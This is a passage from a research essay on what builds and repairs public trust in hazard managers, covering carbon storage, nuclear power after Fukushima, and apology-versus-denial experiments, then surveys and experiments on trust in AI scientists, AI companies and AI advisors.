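Each point of lost trust therefore came with about twice as much lost acceptance when the reason was dishonesty. But this comparison combines two small experiments with different students. Terwel and colleagues did not make it, and nobody has tested the difference. If all the groups in each experiment were about the same size, the 95% confidence interval for the gap between 1.19 and 0.46 runs from roughly −0.3 to 1.7, so the gap could be due to chance.

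The texts differed in severity and sourcing as well as subject. "Often misleading" is a much more serious criticism than "not always accurate", and only the texts about honesty cited a verdict by an outside body. The researchers measured general trust and did not measure perceived competence and integrity separately. Some students may have concluded that an organisation which gives out inaccurate information on a subject it knows little about is not very honest either.

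These results also do not show what happens when a company's values differ from the public's, because the texts varied the company's integrity, not how closely its values matched those of the public. A company that openly pursues aims most people reject might lose as much acceptance as a dishonest one, or much less.

A critic's competence may affect acceptance of a technology more than the company's competence does. When the organisation opposed carbon storage, average acceptance was 4.60 if it seemed incompetent and 3.28 if it seemed competent, a difference of 1.32 points. When it supported storage, the difference was only 0.46. If this applies to AI, a company might gain less by proving its expertise than it loses when a respected scientist speaks out against it. However, each student read about only one organisation, whereas the public usually hears from both supporters and critics.

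### Using a technology without trusting its makers

In 1999 Sjöberg and colleagues surveyed a representative sample of Swedes about information technology. People trusted commercial organisations less than the public authority responsible for computers, but they were very positive about computers. Sjöberg suggests that people judge a technology partly by whether anything could replace it. In two other studies, respondents saw no clear substitute for information technology but thought genetic engineering would be easy to replace.

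Sjöberg got the idea from a railway accident. On 23 December 1864, a freight train ran into a passenger train at Sandsjö in southern Sweden and killed seven people. The line between Stockholm and Malmö had opened only weeks before. Newspapers discussed for months who was to blame, but there was no demand to close the railways. But after the nuclear accidents at Harrisburg and Chernobyl, many Swedes wanted to phase out nuclear power. Sjöberg's explanation is that the alternatives to the railway were slow, expensive and dangerous, while people believed they could get electricity in other ways.

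Suppose an AI assistant saves a bookkeeper work worth €200 a week. She worries that its developer might misuse her clients' records, and would pay €50 a week to be rid of that worry, so the assistant is worth €150 a week to her. After a scandal, she would pay €100 to be rid of it. She trusts the developer much less, but still gains €100 a week, so she keeps using the assistant unless a substitute would give her more.

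Suppose that a rival sells a slightly worse assistant, which saves her €160 and causes her only €20 of worry. It is worth €140 to her, so she would have stayed with the original company before the scandal but would switch afterwards. The scandal reduces her trust by the same amount whether or not the rival exists, but the company loses her as a customer only if she has an alternative.

The bookkeeper considers only risks that she can avoid by cancelling her subscription. If she feared that the company would build a system nobody can control, cancelling would hardly help, because one subscription doesn't affect what the company builds. She would have a reason to vote for strict limits on AI but almost no reason to stop using her assistant.

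People may also feel safe as users while they worry about everyone else. The Swedes in the 1999 survey thought information technology was much riskier for others than for themselves, as people tend to think about smoking and drinking. Sjöberg inferred that they believed they could protect themselves, and expected them to demand less state protection against it than against nuclear power.

Benefits can also lead the same person to accept one product and reject another made in the same way. The Australians in Kelley's surveys overwhelmingly supported genetic modification for medical uses, such as treating cancer, and supported it least for food. The same respondents rated all the products, so the difference can't be explained by some people being more trusting than others. They may have trusted drug companies more than food companies, but a simpler explanation is that they cared more about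 curing cancer than about fresher tomatoes.

People do not always reject technology they consider risky. In *Ethical concerns toward medical artificial intelligence and acceptance intentions*, respondents who saw greater risks in medical AI tended to have a more favourable attitude to it, although they also trusted it less. This result was unexpected and comes from a survey at a single point in time. Perhaps people who have thought seriously about medical AI are more aware of both its dangers and its uses.

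Perceived benefits seem to matter less when a hazard is near people's homes. In *The role of trust in the affective evaluation of novel risks*, people who considered carbon dioxide storage in general took its benefits into account, but attitudes to storage near their own homes depended almost entirely on feelings and trust. A resident may agree that her country needs to store carbon dioxide, but if the site is under her own street, she may care more about who runs it.

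## What incidents do to trust, and what repairs it

In the early 1990s the psychologist Paul Slovic argued that hazard managers lose trust much more easily than they gain it, because bad news lowers trust more than good news raises it. Risk researchers call this the asymmetry principle. Later studies only partly support it. How much trust an organisation loses after an incident also depends on what people thought of it before, and on whether they believe its staff were unable to prevent the incident or did not care enough to try.

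### Forty-five pieces of news

Slovic (1993), in *Perceived risk, trust, and democracy*, attributed conflicts over hazards to distrust rather than to public ignorance or irrationality. He saw this distrust as a side effect of participatory democracy, and thought technological and social changes had made the distrust worse.

His evidence came from a survey about a fictitious nuclear power plant. According to the data record, *Role of Trust in Risk Perception and Risk Management, April 1992* (Slovic, 1998), people read 45 news events and said whether each would raise or lower their trust in the plant's management, and by how much. They rated each event as though it were the only one. Bad news affected trust far more than good news. The only good news with a large effect was that a board of local citizens and environmentalists had gained the legal power to shut the plant down.

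Slovic offered several reasons why trust is easier to lose than to gain. Bad news usually concerns a definite event, such as a leak or a lie, while good news often means that nothing happened, which newspapers rarely report. People also tend to find sources of bad news more believable. Distrust then lasts because people who distrust a plant's managers avoid them, and so have few chances to learn that the managers are better than they thought.

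Good and bad news are hard to compare fairly because nobody knows how to match a good event to an accident of equal importance. A radiation leak is a bigger event than a successful inspection, so even people who gave good and bad news equal weight would react more to the leak. When other researchers reanalysed Slovic's ratings, they found less asymmetry for news about the plant's policies than for news about concrete events. The survey also could not show how trust builds up over time. Thirty quiet years might do a lot for a plant's reputation even though one may do little, but people in the survey considered each event by itself.

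### What people already believe

Poortinga and Pidgeon (2004), in *Trust, the asymmetry principle, and the role of prior beliefs*, surveyed 396 people in Britain about genetically modified food and also found that bad news affected trust more than good news did. But most of the British public opposed such food at the time, and opponents might have taken bad news seriously simply because it confirmed what they already believed.

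An invented example shows how this could produce an asymmetry. Suppose opponents of a technology lower their trust by 3 points after bad news and raise it by 1 point after good news. Supporters lower theirs by 1 point after bad news and raise it by 3 after good news, and undecided people move 2 points either way. If 60% of the public are opponents, 20% are supporters and 20% are undecided, bad news lowers average trust by 2.4 points and good news raises it by 1.6. If the shares of supporters and opponents were swapped, bad news would lower average trust by 1.6 points and good news would raise it by 2.4, and a researcher would conclude that trust is easier to gain than to lose.

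Poortinga and Pidgeon's results mostly fitted this explanation. People with clear views interpreted events in line with those views. But bad news had more effect than good news on people with intermediate attitudes, who had no strong belief to confirm. Slovic's principle may therefore hold mainly for the undecided, who are also the people an organisation with a new technology most needs to persuade.

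Trust in an organisation also affects how people judge news about it. *New Information and Social Trust* (Cvetkovich, Siegrist and colleagues, 2002) reports two surveys on whether trust persists when people receive new information. People who generally distrusted the nuclear power industry judged both good and bad news about it less favourably than people who trusted it. Distrustful people also found bad news more informative than good news, and more informative than trusting people found it.

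Cvetkovich and colleagues suggest that salient value similarity could explain this persistence. Similarly, in the trust, confidence and cooperation model, people judge an organisation's failures less harshly if they trust its motives. This would protect well-trusted organisations from minor incidents, but a distrusted one would be able to do little to improve its reputation by publishing good news.

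### Accuracy and caution

People have to decide what counts as a mistake before they can hold an incident against a hazard manager. Eiser and White's *A Psychological Approach to Understanding* gives the example of a weather forecaster. Someone who is unsure whether it will rain relies on the forecaster if she thinks he is able and willing to make an accurate assessment. But people who depend on a hazard manager may want caution as well as accuracy.

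Suppose two offices issue flood warnings for the same river. Out of 100 storms, 10 cause floods. The first office warns of 9 of them but also issues 30 false alarms. The second warns of only 6 but issues 5 false alarms. The second office is much more accurate, because it is right about 91 storms and the first about only 69. But the first office is more cautious and misses one flood, while the second misses four.

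A family with a house on the riverbank may place more trust in a flood office that warns readily, while a farmer who has to move his cattle after every warning may prefer one that warns rarely. Their choice depends on which mistake they consider worse, so it concerns values as well as skill. When an office fails to warn of a flood, it could be bad at predicting floods, or it could predict them well but warn only when it is nearly certain, perhaps to spare local businesses. Residents who blame the predictions will want better forecasters, but those who blame the reluctance to warn may think the office is willing to risk their lives.

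### Why a lie can count for more than a mistake

The carbon storage experiments started from the finding that people give more weight to good news than to bad when they judge ability, and the reverse when they judge integrity. *Removing the Shadow of Suspicion* (Kim, Ferrin and colleagues, 2004) explains this difference with Reeder and Brewer's 1979 theory. People assume that low ability limits how well somebody can perform, but that an expert can still perform badly on a bad day.

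People make the opposite assumption about honesty. They expect an honest person to be honest in every situation, but they think a dishonest person may lie or tell the truth, depending on which helps that person. Terwel cites Skowronski and Carlston (1989) and Reeder and Brewer for this pattern.

Rational people could also show this pattern. Suppose someone thinks a company is equally likely to be skilled or unskilled, and that skilled companies succeed at a very hard task 60% of the time and unskilled ones 5% of the time. If the company succeeds, their estimate of the chance that it is skilled should rise from 50% to 0.60 / (0.60 + 0.05) ≈ 92%. If it fails, their estimate should fall only to about 30%.

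Now suppose that honest companies mislead the public 1% of the time and dishonest ones 30% of the time. One truthful statement raises the chance that a company is honest from 50% to 59%, but one lie lowers it to 3%. The company would then need ten truthful statements in a row to get back to 50%. By contrast, after a failure at the hard task, one success would raise the chance that the company is skilled to about 83%, well above where it started.

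An incident is therefore likely to do more lasting damage if people read it as an integrity violation than as a competence failure. A lie also makes people doubt whatever the organisation says later, including its apology and its published safety record.

The prediction is less convincing for skill at preventing disasters. Almost any operator can get through a year without one, and a good operator should hardly ever have one. If skilled operators have a 1% chance of a disaster each year and unskilled ones a 20% chance, a disaster is much stronger evidence about an operator's skill than a year without one, which is much more like the pattern for honesty.

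| What people are judging | Chance after good news | Chance after bad news |
|---|---|---|
| Skill at a very hard task | 92% | 30% |
| Honesty | 59% | 3% |
| Skill at preventing disasters | 55% | 5% |

All three chances start at 50%, and in this example an operator needs 15 years without another disaster to get back to that level. So people could lose trust for a long time even if they see an accident purely as a competence failure. For an AI company, a failed product launch would be like the failure at the hard task, and a failure to contain a system would be more like the disaster.

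Researchers have partly tested the prediction. In Terwel's experiments on carbon storage, a reputation for dishonesty seemed to reduce acceptance more than a reputation for incompetence, but the student participants read general descriptions of an organisation, not an account of an incident. Rhodes, Clarke and Yamaguchi cite earlier research for the claim that integrity violations erode more trust than competence violations. This supports the first half of the prediction, that the immediate damage is greater. To test the second half, researchers would have to give people two explanations of the same accident and follow up with them months or years later.

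People may also not separate failures of competence from failures of integrity. In a pilot study by Kim and colleagues, 71 students heard that a job applicant had filed an incorrect tax return. Those told she did not know the tax rules well enough also thought less of her integrity, and those told she had done it deliberately also thought less of her competence. The researchers suspect this happened because they stopped the video right after the accusation, when students might have expected to hear more. But the public often has to judge an incident at that same point, before hearing more.

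### Trust after Fukushima

On 11 March 2011 an earthquake and tsunami caused meltdowns at the Fukushima Daiichi nuclear power plant in north-eastern Japan. The Japanese government later concluded from a national institute's surveys that the public had lost trust in scientists generally. Nakayachi (2015), in *Examining Public Trust in Risk‐Managing Organizations After a Major Disaster*, considered those surveys too limited to support this conclusion. He compared a survey of 1,192 people from 2008 with one of 1,138 people from 2012. Trust had fallen in organisations that dealt with earthquakes and nuclear accidents, but it had held steady or risen in organisations that dealt with many other hazards, especially in areas the earthquake had not affected.

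People therefore seem to have blamed particular organisations rather than everyone who manages risks. Nakayachi considers this only partly good news, because people who trust risk managers highly sometimes prepare less for disasters themselves.

In *Trust in organizations concerned with risks of the Great East Japan Earthquake*, Nakayachi, Kudo and Ozaki (2014) examined what trust depended on after the disaster. They asked 639 people about eight organisations shortly after the earthquake and again a year later. Trust in six of the eight stayed at about the same level, which suggests that where trust was low, it had not recovered much within a year. The surveys cannot show how much trust the organisations lost in the disaster itself, because they began afterwards.

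In a lecture on this research, *信頼の心理学* ("The Psychology of Trust"), Nakayachi (2019) reported that TEPCO had the lowest trust, followed by the country's nuclear safety agency. The railway company JR West, included only for comparison, came third from the bottom. One of its trains had derailed near Amagasaki in 2005, killing 107 people. Lingering distrust from the accident is a plausible explanation for the company's low ranking six years later, but the survey cannot show whether that was the cause.

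The researchers also estimated how well three judgements predicted trust in each organisation. The table shows the weights for TEPCO and for the Meteorological Research Institute, which people trusted much more.

| Organisation | Shared values | Ability | Motivation |
|---|---|---|---|
| TEPCO | 0.67 | 0.15 | 0.15 |
| Meteorological Research Institute | 0.25 | 0.48 | 0.26 |

Nakayachi's explanation is that people care about ability once they take shared values for granted, but when an organisation is in serious trouble, they ask whether it shares their values. Most respondents thought the institute did, so their trust in it varied mainly with how capable they found it. Nakayachi and colleagues also found that, across the organisations, shared values predicted trust better where trust was lower, and a second study of 1,030 people replicated this pattern.

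These weights do not show that TEPCO lost trust because of its values. TEPCO's ability, like the water regulator's competence, may have received a low weight only because nearly everyone rated it the same way, in this case as poor.

The questions about shared values also covered more than agreement about aims. Nakayachi's *リスク認知と信頼* ("Risk Perception and Trust"), a set of slides for a Japanese government working group on nuclear safety, lists them as whether the organisation sees things from the respondent's level, shares the respondent's feelings and agrees with the respondent about what is important. An evacuee who says that TEPCO does not share her feelings may mean that its managers do not care what happened to her, which would be a judgement of their integrity, in the sense of concern for the public.

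Just after the earthquake, people trusted Kansai Electric, a power company in western Japan, fairly well, and shared values influenced that trust less than ability and motivation did. A year later, trust had fallen and the weight for shared values had risen to 0.45. Nakayachi links the fall to the restart of the company's Ōi nuclear plant. But the reactors restarted in July 2012, three months after the second survey, so respondents must have been reacting to the plan to restart them and the public argument about it.

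This comparison avoids differences between organisations. But the argument over Ōi was about whether Japan should use nuclear power at all, and people may have paid more attention to values because they disagreed about that goal, not because trust was low. To separate the two explanations, researchers would need to study an accident at an organisation whose goals nobody disputes.

### The same accident in other countries

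The Fukushima accident also changed opinion about nuclear power stations that TEPCO did not run. Siegrist and Visschers (2013), in *Acceptance of nuclear power*, surveyed the same 463 people in German-speaking Switzerland in autumn 2010, in March 2011 just after the accident, and in October 2011. The accident reduced respondents' acceptance of nuclear power. Because the same people answered each time, the change could not have come from a difference between samples.

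Some of these changes lasted. *Why have some people changed their attitudes toward nuclear power* (Siegrist, Sütterlin and Keller, 2014) compared answers from about 15 months before the accident with answers from about 20 months after it. Some former supporters had become opposed or undecided.

In Britain, by contrast, opinion changed little. The environmental writer George Monbiot said the accident had turned him from neutral to supportive of nuclear power. He accepted that the plant's designers and managers had failed, but argued that an old, poorly designed plant had been hit by an enormous earthquake and tsunami and, as far as anyone knew, nobody had yet received a lethal dose of radiation. An opponent could read the same facts as proof that companies cannot be relied on to run nuclear plants.

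In *The changing risk perception towards nuclear power in China*, Chen, Zhou and colleagues returned, three years after the accident, to an area they had studied earlier. Trust, acceptance, and perceptions of risk and benefit had all recovered. This does not fit a strong version of the asymmetry principle, in which lost trust may never return. However, the managers who had failed were in another country, and respondents may have found it easier to trust their own managers again because their own had done nothing wrong.

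The recovery was also incomplete. *The changing risk perception towards nuclear power in China* reports that people were more opposed to a nuclear power station in their own city than before the accident, and much less tolerant of incidents. An operator with the same average trust as before could therefore lose it more quickly after its next mistake, and a survey that measured only trust would not show this.

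### Apology or denial

Kim and colleagues ran the best-known experiments on repairing trust. They reasoned that an apology lowers trust by confirming the accused person's guilt and raises it by signaling that she intends to do better. A denial leaves room for doubt about her guilt but gives no sign that anything will change.

Kim and colleagues expected apologies to work better than denials after a competence failure, and denials to work better after an integrity violation. They reasoned that admitting a competence failure should do little harm, because one failure is weak evidence of low ability and people can believe that someone will learn. Admitting an integrity violation confirms that the person is dishonest, and people have little reason to believe a promise of future honesty from someone who has just admitted to lying.

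In the first experiment, 200 students played a manager who was hiring a senior tax accountant. They watched a video of a job interview in which the recruiter said the applicant's former employer had accused her of filing a tax return that understated a client's capital gains. Half the students heard that she had not known the tax rules well enough, and the other half heard that she had done it on purpose. The applicant either took responsibility, apologised and said it would not happen again, or denied the accusation and blamed office politics.

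The results mostly confirmed the prediction. When the accusation concerned integrity, students thought the applicant more honest, were more willing to hire her and would give her more responsibility if she denied it than if she apologized. When it concerned competence, an apology generally worked better. But this pattern did not reliably appear in ratings of her competence or in a general measure of willingness to take risks with her.

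The effects on what students would do were also small. Squaring the standardised weights suggests that the match between accusation and response accounted for about 19% of the differences in perceived integrity, but only 4% in willingness to hire the applicant and 2% in how much responsibility students would give her. Neither response fully repaired trust. Comparison with the pilot study suggests that students trusted the applicant more after she responded than right after the accusation, but less than before it.

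### When the truth comes out

Kim and colleagues repeated the experiment with 444 students, who also read an official ruling that the applicant was guilty or innocent. Apologies still worked better for competence failures, and denials for integrity violations, even though the students now knew the truth. This suggests that the responses did more than change students' minds about whether she was guilty.

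The better response overall also depended on the ruling. Applicants found guilty did better with students if they had apologised, and those found innocent did better if they had denied the accusation, perhaps because an innocent applicant who apologised had confessed to something she had not done.

In one troubling exception, students who knew that the applicant had lied when she denied an integrity violation judged her almost as favourably on most measures as students who had heard her confess. She had little to lose by lying, and would have gained if nobody had found out. Kim and colleagues warn that managers may need to reward honesty more strongly.

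A company that treated these results as advice would run a bigger risk than the applicant, who told one lie in one interview soon before the experiment ended. A company's denial can lead to months of investigations in which documents and witnesses repeatedly contradict it. If the original incident was only a competence failure, a false denial also gives people their first good reason to question the company's integrity.

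A company also cannot decide how the public reads an incident. If some people think its engineers made an honest mistake and others think its executives hid a known danger, an apology may reassure the first group and confirm the suspicions of the second. Silence does not solve this problem. In *Silence Speaks Volumes*, Ferrin, Kim and colleagues (2007) tested reticence, in which the accused neither confirms nor denies the accusation, and found it a poor response to both kinds of violation. Reticence leaves the question of guilt open and promises no improvement.

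### Do companies get the same treatment?

Most experiments on corporate crises have found that an apology helps a company's image more than a denial does. Fuoli, van de Weijer and Paradis (2017), in *Denial outperforms apology in repairing organizational trust despite strong evidence of guilt*, point out that these experiments mostly concerned accidents, such as plane crashes and faulty products. If people regard accidents as competence failures, the findings agree with those of Kim and colleagues. The companies also had little room for denial, because they could not plausibly deny an event such as a plane crash.

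Fuoli and colleagues tested an integrity violation. At Lund University in Sweden, 282 students read newspaper articles about Renergi, a fictitious Swedish energy company whose executives were accused of bribing foreign officials. In one version, the accusations were unproven and the alleged recipients denied taking money. In the other, hidden-camera footage showed an Indian official accepting a bribe from a Renergi executive. The company then either apologised or denied the accusations.

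Denial worked better than apology when the evidence was weak, as the researchers expected. They also expected apology to work better when the evidence was strong, but even after reading about the footage, students thought the company more honest and more caring if it denied the bribery than if it apologized. An apology also did no better than denial at restoring their view of the company's ability or their willingness to rely on it.

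This result is worrying for anyone who hopes that openness helps a company, but it concerns only the first few days of a scandal. The students never learned whether the company was guilty, and they completed the task in about twenty minutes. Denial did not make them trust Renergi either. Across all groups, perceived integrity averaged 2.91 on a scale from 1 to 7, and willingness to rely on the company averaged 2.66.

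Research on customers also gives some support for both responses. *An Empirical Examination of Organisational Trust Recovery* compares six ways to recover trust after competence and integrity violations and identifies apology and denial as the most effective. Their effect on customers' satisfaction and loyalty depended on whether they made the company seem trustworthy. But people who live near a chemical plant cannot judge its safety for themselves the way a shop's customers can judge its next delivery.

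### Beyond words

Nakayachi is pessimistic about repairing trust. Companies often ask him what to do after a scandal, and he answers that they can improve their skills but cannot easily come to share the public's values. Someone who believes companies exist to take money from consumers will not change her mind just because a company says it is on her side.

Talking about effort can make things worse. In 2000, after contaminated milk from the Japanese dairy company Snow Brand had made thousands of people ill, its president told reporters that he had not slept. This was true, but Nakayachi thinks people thought he was working to protect the company's reputation, not to help its victims. A reporter replied that he had not slept either, and asked about the patients in hospital. Hardly anyone criticised the reporter, because he seemed concerned about the patients. Fuoli and colleagues give a similar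 example from the 2010 oil spill in the Gulf of Mexico, when BP's chief executive said he wanted his life back.

Nakayachi also doubts that companies can restore trust by advertising better technology. After a rail crash or a nuclear accident, new equipment does not address distrust of the people operating it. This seems right if the public sees the incident as an integrity violation, but he did not test in his surveys whether better equipment restores trust after a competence failure.

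Outside monitoring may help with both kinds of incident. Nakayachi compares it to an exchange of hostages between feudal lords. A lord who has handed over his heir is unlikely to invade his neighbour, because he would lose the boy. Similarly, a company that gives inspectors full access would suffer for its own misconduct. Nakayachi questions whether this counts as trust, since the neighbour relies on the hostage rather than the lord's good intentions. Monitoring may still lead to trust if the company volunteers for it, because a company that planned to cheat would have a reason to refuse.

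Slovic's respondents reacted most favourably to this kind of arrangement when they imagined a citizens' board that could close the plant. Poortinga and Pidgeon found that people considered four measures especially important for maintaining trust in regulation: labels on genetically modified products, a test to detect modified ingredients, public consultation and legal liability for damage. With labels and a reliable test, shoppers could avoid modified food even if they did not believe its makers. But people gave these answers before anything had gone wrong, and they might be harder to satisfy after a scandal.

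## What predicts trust in AI companies, AI researchers and AI systems

As of December 2026, no study seems to have compared shared values with competence as predictors of trust in AI companies. Nakayachi and colleagues made this comparison for TEPCO after the Fukushima accident, but nobody appears to have repeated it for OpenAI, Google or Anthropic.

Such a study would not be hard to run. Researchers could ask the same people how much they trust a company, whether it shares their values, and how good they think it is at building AI systems and at controlling them. They could also describe a fictional company to several groups, changing one of these qualities at a time. Until somebody does this, the closest evidence comes from surveys about AI scientists, surveys that treat trust in companies as a single score, and experiments with AI systems.

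### AI scientists seem competent but not trustworthy

*Public perceptions of AI science and scientists relatively more negative* (Walter, Ophir and colleagues, 2025) compares how US adults see AI scientists, climate scientists and scientists in general. Respondents rated each group from 1 to 5 on 13 items. The ratings of AI scientists and scientists in general come from a survey of 1,716 people in February 2025, and the ratings of climate scientists come from 1,538 people in November 2023.

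The table shows average ratings on four of the items. A higher score is always more favourable, so a low score for unintended consequences means people think the scientists' work causes them.

| Item | AI scientists | Scientists in general | Climate scientists |
|---|---|---|---|
| Competent | 3.65 | 3.91 | 3.83 |
| Trustworthy | 2.97 | 3.56 | 3.62 |
| Share my values | 2.67 | 3.19 | 3.31 |
| Unintended consequences | 2.33 | 2.85 | 2.99 |

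Americans rated AI scientists only 0.26 points below scientists in general on competence, but 0.59 points below them on trustworthiness and 0.52 on shared values. If trust depended only on competence, and fell by one point for each point of competence, the trustworthiness gap would also be 0.26. Something else must account for the rest, and a perceived difference in values is an obvious candidate. AI scientists trailed climate scientists in a similar pattern, by 0.18 points on competence, 0.65 on trustworthiness and 0.64 on shared values.

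This is the best evidence that values matter for trust in the people who develop AI, but it is indirect, because averages for the whole public can't show which individuals trust AI scientists. Perhaps nearly everyone doubts that AI scientists share their values, and the minority who trust them anyway are those who find them most competent. In that case, perceived competence would predict an individual's trust better than perceived shared values, even though values explain why AI scientists are rated lower than other scientists. Walter and colleagues have put their data online, so other researchers could check this.

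The lowest score, 2.33 for unintended consequences, could support either side of the dispute. Some respondents might think that AI scientists try to prevent harm but don't understand their own systems well enough, which would be a doubt about their skill at controlling AI. Others might think that AI scientists know the dangers and press on regardless. Respondents who rate AI scientists as competent may also be thinking of their skill at building AI, which is visible in chatbots and image generators. The small gap in competence therefore doesn't show that the public is satisfied with AI scientists' ability to keep AI under control.

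Changes over time are weak evidence against the idea that competence produces trust. Between February 2024 and February 2025, AI scientists' average rating for competence rose from 3.55 to 3.65, and their rating for benefiting the respondent personally rose from 3.15 to 3.34, but their ratings for trustworthiness and shared values hardly changed. Even if each extra point of competence added half a point of trust, trust would have risen by only 0.05 points, too little for the survey to detect.

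It is also unclear which values people had in mind. For climate scientists, they were probably political values. Respondents' ideology accounted for 31% of the differences in overall ratings of climate scientists and 17% for scientists in general, but only 2% for AI scientists in 2025. These percentages cover all 13 items together, so ideology might matter more for the item on values. Still, Americans' doubts about AI scientists did not simply follow party lines. An illustrator worried about her income and a pastor worried about machines that imitate people could both have said that AI scientists do not share their values.

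The term "AI scientist" is also vague. One respondent may have pictured a university professor and another an engineer at OpenAI. People who distrust AI companies could therefore have rated AI scientists low because they think of them as company employees.

Walter and colleagues also examined support for federal funding of AI research, which is a form of acceptance. In 2025, perceived benefit was the best predictor, with a standardised weight of 0.31, compared with 0.16 for credibility. For climate science, credibility was the stronger predictor, at 0.33 compared with 0.16 for benefit. The AI result fits the earlier finding that perceived benefits are often more closely related to acceptance than trust is. But the credibility score appears to combine competence, trustworthiness and shared values, so we can't tell which of them made people more willing to support funding for AI research.

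### A single score for trust in AI companies

The survey behind *Public Opinion and The Rise of Digital Minds* came closer to the question for companies. *Public Opinion on AI Safety* (Pauketat, Bullock and Anthis, 2023) describes the survey, which 1,099 US adults took between May and July 2023. The survey asked how much they trusted companies as a part of AI systems, on a scale from 1 to 7. It also asked whether they trusted the creators of large language models, such as OpenAI, to put safety over profits, and whether they trusted an AI's creators to control all its current and future versions.

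The question about safety and profits concerns integrity, meaning care for the public. It is also close to a question about shared values for anyone who thinks safety should come first. The question about control concerns competence, specifically the skill people have most reason to worry about. Comparing how well answers to these two questions predict trust in companies would have been a reasonable first test of the dispute.

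*Public Opinion and The Rise of Digital Minds* instead averages all three answers into one score for trust in the AI industry. The researchers counted "yes" as 7, "not sure" as 4 and "no" as 1. Someone who gave one of each answer would therefore get the same score as someone who answered "not sure" three times.

| Respondent | Trust in companies | Safety over profits | Control | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
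| Retired engineer | 4 | 7 | 1 | 4 |
| Lawyer | 4 | 1 | 7 | 4 |

An engineer who believes AI companies mean well but lack competence can have the same average trust score as a lawyer who thinks they could control their systems but would rather make money. The average also includes general trust in companies, which researchers would be trying to explain in a study of values and competence.

*From tools to thieves* (2025) reports a similar score for AI itself. Its trust index combines survey respondents' beliefs that AI's output will be accurate, that AI will have a positive effect on most people, and that it will be safe and secure to use. The paper uses these beliefs as measures of ability, benevolence and integrity, respectively. But making a product secure takes skill, so a respondent could doubt that AI will be safe without thinking anybody is dishonest.

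The Sentience Institute, the non-profit that ran the 2023 survey, reports some results for the separate questions about companies. It found that 23% of US adults trusted AI companies to put safety over profits and 27% trusted an AI's creators to keep control of it. The average answers were 3.19 for safety over profits and apparently about 3.4 for control. *Public Opinion and The Rise of Digital Minds* gives 4.84 for control, but this is almost certainly a copying error. The same figure appears beside a question about governments, and it is too high to fit the 27% result. Even if everyone who said yes had answered 7 and everyone else had answered 4, the average would be only 0.27 × 7 + 0.73 × 4 = 4.81.

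In 2023, about as many Americans doubted AI companies' motives as doubted their ability to control AI. But the question about control was more demanding. Somebody could admire a company's safety engineers and still doubt that they can control every future version of a system. Many more people might have said yes if asked whether the company can control the systems it sells today.

These respondents seem to have distinguished between motives and control better than the Nebraska landowners distinguished between competence and values. The published reliability of the three-question score implies that the answers correlated at about 0.5 on average, while the weakest correlation in Nebraska was 0.87. Hamm and colleagues corrected the Nebraska correlations for measurement error, which explains part of the difference. Still, a correlation of 0.5 is low enough to estimate separate effects. The survey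 data are public, so anyone could test whether views about profits or views about control better predict trust in companies. This would be the first such test, though the data are several years old.

People's trust in companies may also reflect a general trust in large institutions. The score for companies correlated at 0.68 with a single question about trust in governments, even though the two have very different jobs in AI. But the two questions had the same wording and scale, which can raise a correlation by itself, as Sjöberg pointed out for trust and risk. By contrast, Pauketat and colleagues found some trust in the engineers involved in AI, so people may separate the staff who build a system from the firm that employs them.

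People who trusted AI companies more were less likely to want limits on AI. Each standard deviation increase in trust was associated with 0.27 standard deviations less support for slowing AI development and 0.11 less for banning some kinds of advanced AI. After controlling for perceived risk, the association with support for slowing development fell to 0.14, and the association with support for bans was no longer significant. These results don't show whether a company would win more support by convincing people of its good intentions or of its ability to control AI.

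### The users' own competence

*User trust in AI and major tech companies in twelve countries* (Cvetkovic, Savolainen and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 11,259 people in autumn 2024. All had experience with AI technologies, which included robot vacuum cleaners and smart watches as well as chatbots. Respondents rated their trust in AI in general, in companies that develop AI (such as OpenAI and Google), and in large social media companies.

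A press release from Tampere University, where the study was based, lists "competence" among the factors that mattered only in some countries. This refers to how competent people feel when they use new technology, so the result doesn't show whether people care how good AI companies are at their job. One of the statements used to measure it was that new technologies had made the respondent feel insecure about her abilities. A pensioner who struggles with her phone would score low on this measure even if she thought OpenAI's engineers were excellent.

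Cvetkovic and colleagues estimated separate weights for each of the 12 countries. The table shows the simple average of these weights for three predictors.

| Predictor | AI in general | Companies developing AI | Social media giants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positive attitude to AI | 0.33 | 0.24 | 0.14 |
| Feeling close to others through technology | 0.29 | 0.30 | 0.32 |
| Feeling competent with technology | 0.02 | −0.02 | −0.06 |

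Feeling competent did not significantly predict trust in AI companies in any of the countries. A positive attitude to AI predicted it everywhere except Ireland. We would expect this on the associationist account. The weights for attitude also get smaller as the object of trust becomes less closely connected with AI, from AI itself to the companies that develop it to social media firms. However, people might just as well like AI because they trust the companies behind it.

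The most consistent predictor was whether technology helped people feel close to others who mattered to them. Cvetkovic and colleagues suggest that a sense of belonging among users makes them feel supported and therefore trust the technology. I am less sure, because closeness predicted trust in AI, AI companies and social media firms about equally well. That could also happen if some respondents tend to choose high numbers. These people would agree with both the positive sample statement about closeness and the negative one about competence, so they would appear to trust everyone and feel close to others but incompetent. This habit could make closeness look more important than it is and hide a modest effect of competence.

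The study is large and covers six continents, but feeling close to others and feeling competent are not judgements about a company. The results therefore don't show whether any participants thought OpenAI shared their values, or whether they would trust it more if it did.

### AI systems that agree with their users

Researchers have directly tested how shared values affect trust in AI systems. Most of these studies were done before ChatGPT's release in late 2022, so few participants had ever talked to a capable AI model. These earlier studies suggest how people may judge machines, but they don't measure what people think of current AI systems.

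Ryosuke Yokoi and Kazuya Nakayachi applied the theory of salient value similarity, which comes from risk research, to AI. In *The effects of shared policy of medical treatment on trust* (2018), they asked 165 people to imagine receiving medical care. Participants trusted an AI more if it favoured the same treatment policy as they did, and the same was true of a human. Overall, they trusted the AI less than the human. A second study with 139 people produced mostly the same results.

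The next experiment, reported in *Study on effect of shared investing strategy on trust in AI* (Yokoi and Nakayachi, 2019), seemed to show the opposite. In it, 101 students played an investment game with advice from an AI. They first chose whether they preferred large investments of 10 points or small ones of 1 point. The AI then recommended the preferred size in eight of ten rounds for half the students, and the other size in eight of ten rounds for the rest. In both groups, six of its ten recommendations turned out well.

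Yokoi and Nakayachi reported that perceived ability had a significant effect on trust, while a shared strategy did not. The published averages, on a scale from 1 to 5, suggest a more complicated picture than competence simply mattering more than values.

| Rating of the AI | Shared strategy | Opposed strategy |
|---|---|---|
| Trust | 3.27 | 2.85 |
| Ability | 3.10 | 2.74 |
| Integrity | 3.48 | 3.16 |

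Students trusted the AI 0.42 points more if it shared their strategy. Without adjusting for other factors, this difference is statistically significant (*t* ≈ 2.9, *p* < 0.01). It narrowly lost significance only when the researchers controlled for perceived ability and integrity.

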